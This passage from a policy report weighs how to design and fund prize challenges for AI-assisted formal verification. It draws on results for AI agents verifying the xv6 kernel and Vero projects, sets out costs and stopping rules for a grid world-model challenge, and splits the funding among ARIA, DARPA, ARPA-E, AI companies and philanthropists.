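Researchers then tested agents on whole projects. Ye and colleagues gave agents 90 minutes to write the code for each Vero project and prove that it met every specification. GPT-5.5 completed 27 of the 43 projects at its highest reasoning setting, but only two at its medium setting. Ten projects were not completed by any configuration tested. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so the current score is probably higher.

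The difference between the two settings should worry a sponsor, because one company could turn a hard target into an easy one by letting an existing model think for longer.

xv6 is a stronger test because it is a complete operating system core that its developers did not design for verification. It has 6,657 lines of code, and two researchers verified it in 102 days, including the time they spent building the proof framework. If both worked on it throughout, their pace was about 11,900 lines per person-year. The seL4 team managed about 340. That is roughly a 35-fold improvement, in line with the 20- to 40-fold fall in cost that *The Prover Is the Judge* reports for its own software.

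The two projects proved different things. The xv6 proof is harder in some respects because it covers the hardware and many processors working at once, but it does not establish that programs keep making progress or that one program cannot leak data to another. Both researchers work at MIT, where xv6 comes from, and knew the system well. They also typed about 6,000 prompts to guide the agents, so a less expert team would probably be slower.

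At the xv6 pace, three people could verify about 4,000 lines in one of ARIA's six-week build periods. That is twice the size of the 2,000-line component that looked ambitious when ARIA opened its call, less than five months before the xv6 result appeared.

The choice of proof language has also become less important. After finishing the project in Rocq, the researchers asked an agent to translate all of it into Lean. The agent needed some supervision and produced a proof about half as long. If a contest set separate targets for each language based on the 2025 scores, those targets would reflect a difference that agents can now largely remove.

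These results are about software, and none bounds the behaviour of a neural network in an uncertain world. The grid target should therefore stay difficult for longer than the software targets, but a sponsor cannot assume that it will stay difficult until 2031.

### Keeping the target useful

Short cycles are the best way to keep the two software challenges from becoming too easy. With ARIA's sprints, organisers can replace easy targets every eight weeks, though attacks and review take up a quarter of the time. Teams would rarely be able to finish a validated grid model in eight weeks.

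Targets that get harder in stages suit work that needs longer preparation. ARPA-E held three grid challenges, each harder than the last, and required funded teams to spend their prize money from the first on preparing for the second. That kept good teams working, but the number of teams in the final fell from 26 to 16. The added difficulty may have driven some away, though the pandemic and the end of their funding could also explain the fall.

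AI has made it easier for entrants to update their proofs when the software changes. During the xv6 project, the developers updated the kernel 26 times, and each update required changes to the proof. For the 25 updates that the researchers could measure, the AI agents took a median of 35 minutes to make those changes. The slowest took 12.2 hours because the specification had changed as well as the code. Organisers could therefore tighten a software specification during a contest without making most teams start again.

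A reserve lets a sponsor add methods or teams that did not exist at the start. In the $52.7 million programme, holding back a quarter of the money for teams and computing would set aside $9 million, enough to fund three new teams for the second year. Ammann reports that ARIA's applications area still had unallocated funds in May 2026, which helped make the cybersecurity call possible. But a reserve leaves less for the first teams, and a government sponsor may lose money that it does not spend by a deadline.

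Early stopping rules could save the most on the grid challenge. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the world model fails its tests at month 18. By then the sponsor would have spent about $32 million. If it stops at that point, the expected cost of the challenge is:

0.3 × $32 million + 0.7 × $123 million ≈ $96 million

Without the rule, the sponsor could spend the full $123 million on proofs about a model nobody trusts. The 30 per cent figure is invented, but the rule saves about $9 million for every 10 percentage points of risk.

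The sponsor's power to end the challenge needs limits, because teams will not give up other work if it can stop whenever it likes. The rules could allow it to stop only if the model fails a published test, if an outsider meets the goal first, or if no team has a valid certificate for a smaller network by month 36. Giving all five grid teams three months' notice would cost about $5 million, including computing.

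The organisers need little more than a list of harder replacements for the components. The funded programme should combine short cycles with a reserve. The grid challenge needs a firm decision at month 18, with smaller networks as intermediate targets, because a sponsor cannot sensibly redesign its world model every two months.

### Who could pay for each version

One philanthropist could fund the $11 million component prize, which is close to the amount XTX set aside for the AIMO Prize and to Alex Gerko's gift for work on Lean. AI companies could cover the $1.2 million computing budget with credits, about what three of them gave the AI Cyber Challenge finalists.

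DARPA could easily pay for the challenge, but the $2.4 million in prize money is just above the level at which a defence prize needs the under secretary's approval. Cutting each prize from $300,000 to $250,000 would bring the total down to $2 million and avoid that step.

The funded programme is within DARPA's range, since the agency spent about the same on the Cyber Grand Challenge. ARIA's £20 million would cover about half. A joint budget could look like this:

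| Source | Contribution | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA or a similar public funder | $25.4 million | Teams, red team and part of the administration |
| AI companies | $16.8 million in credits | Computing |
| A philanthropist | $10.5 million | Specifications, prizes, deployment and the remaining administration |

This is an illustration, and none of these funders has offered the money. ARIA would need to make a new commitment, because Safeguarded AI ends in late 2027, before the teams would finish. Credits could cover the whole computing budget only if the teams could do all their work on the donors' models.

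The most any sponsor in the table committed to a single effort was DARPA's $81.3 million for verified military vehicles. A $123 million grid challenge would therefore probably need several public funders, each paying for the part closest to its own work.

An energy agency is the natural sponsor for the world model and the trial with a grid operator, which together cost $40 million. ARPA-E supported its contest for almost nine years, and two American grid operators now use software that one entrant developed for it. DARPA, ARIA or both could pay $43.5 million for the teams and the red team. Companies could provide $21 million in computing credits, and philanthropists could fund the $10 million purse. The partners would have to share the remaining cost, $8.2 million for administration.

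Smaller contributions in kind would also help. Eight software companies donated the optimisation tools that ARPA-E's organisers used in their evaluations. Grid operators' records of past faults and near misses would be more valuable, and the operators could contribute them if the organisers agreed to keep the sensitive parts private.

Joint funding creates a risk that one partner will leave after the others have started. The energy agency should commit first, because the other contributions are of little use without a world model. The remaining partners could sign agreements that take effect only if the model passes its tests at month 18. The agency would then risk about $32 million on the model and its administration, and no other sponsor would have to pay for proofs about a grid model that engineers consider unrealistic.
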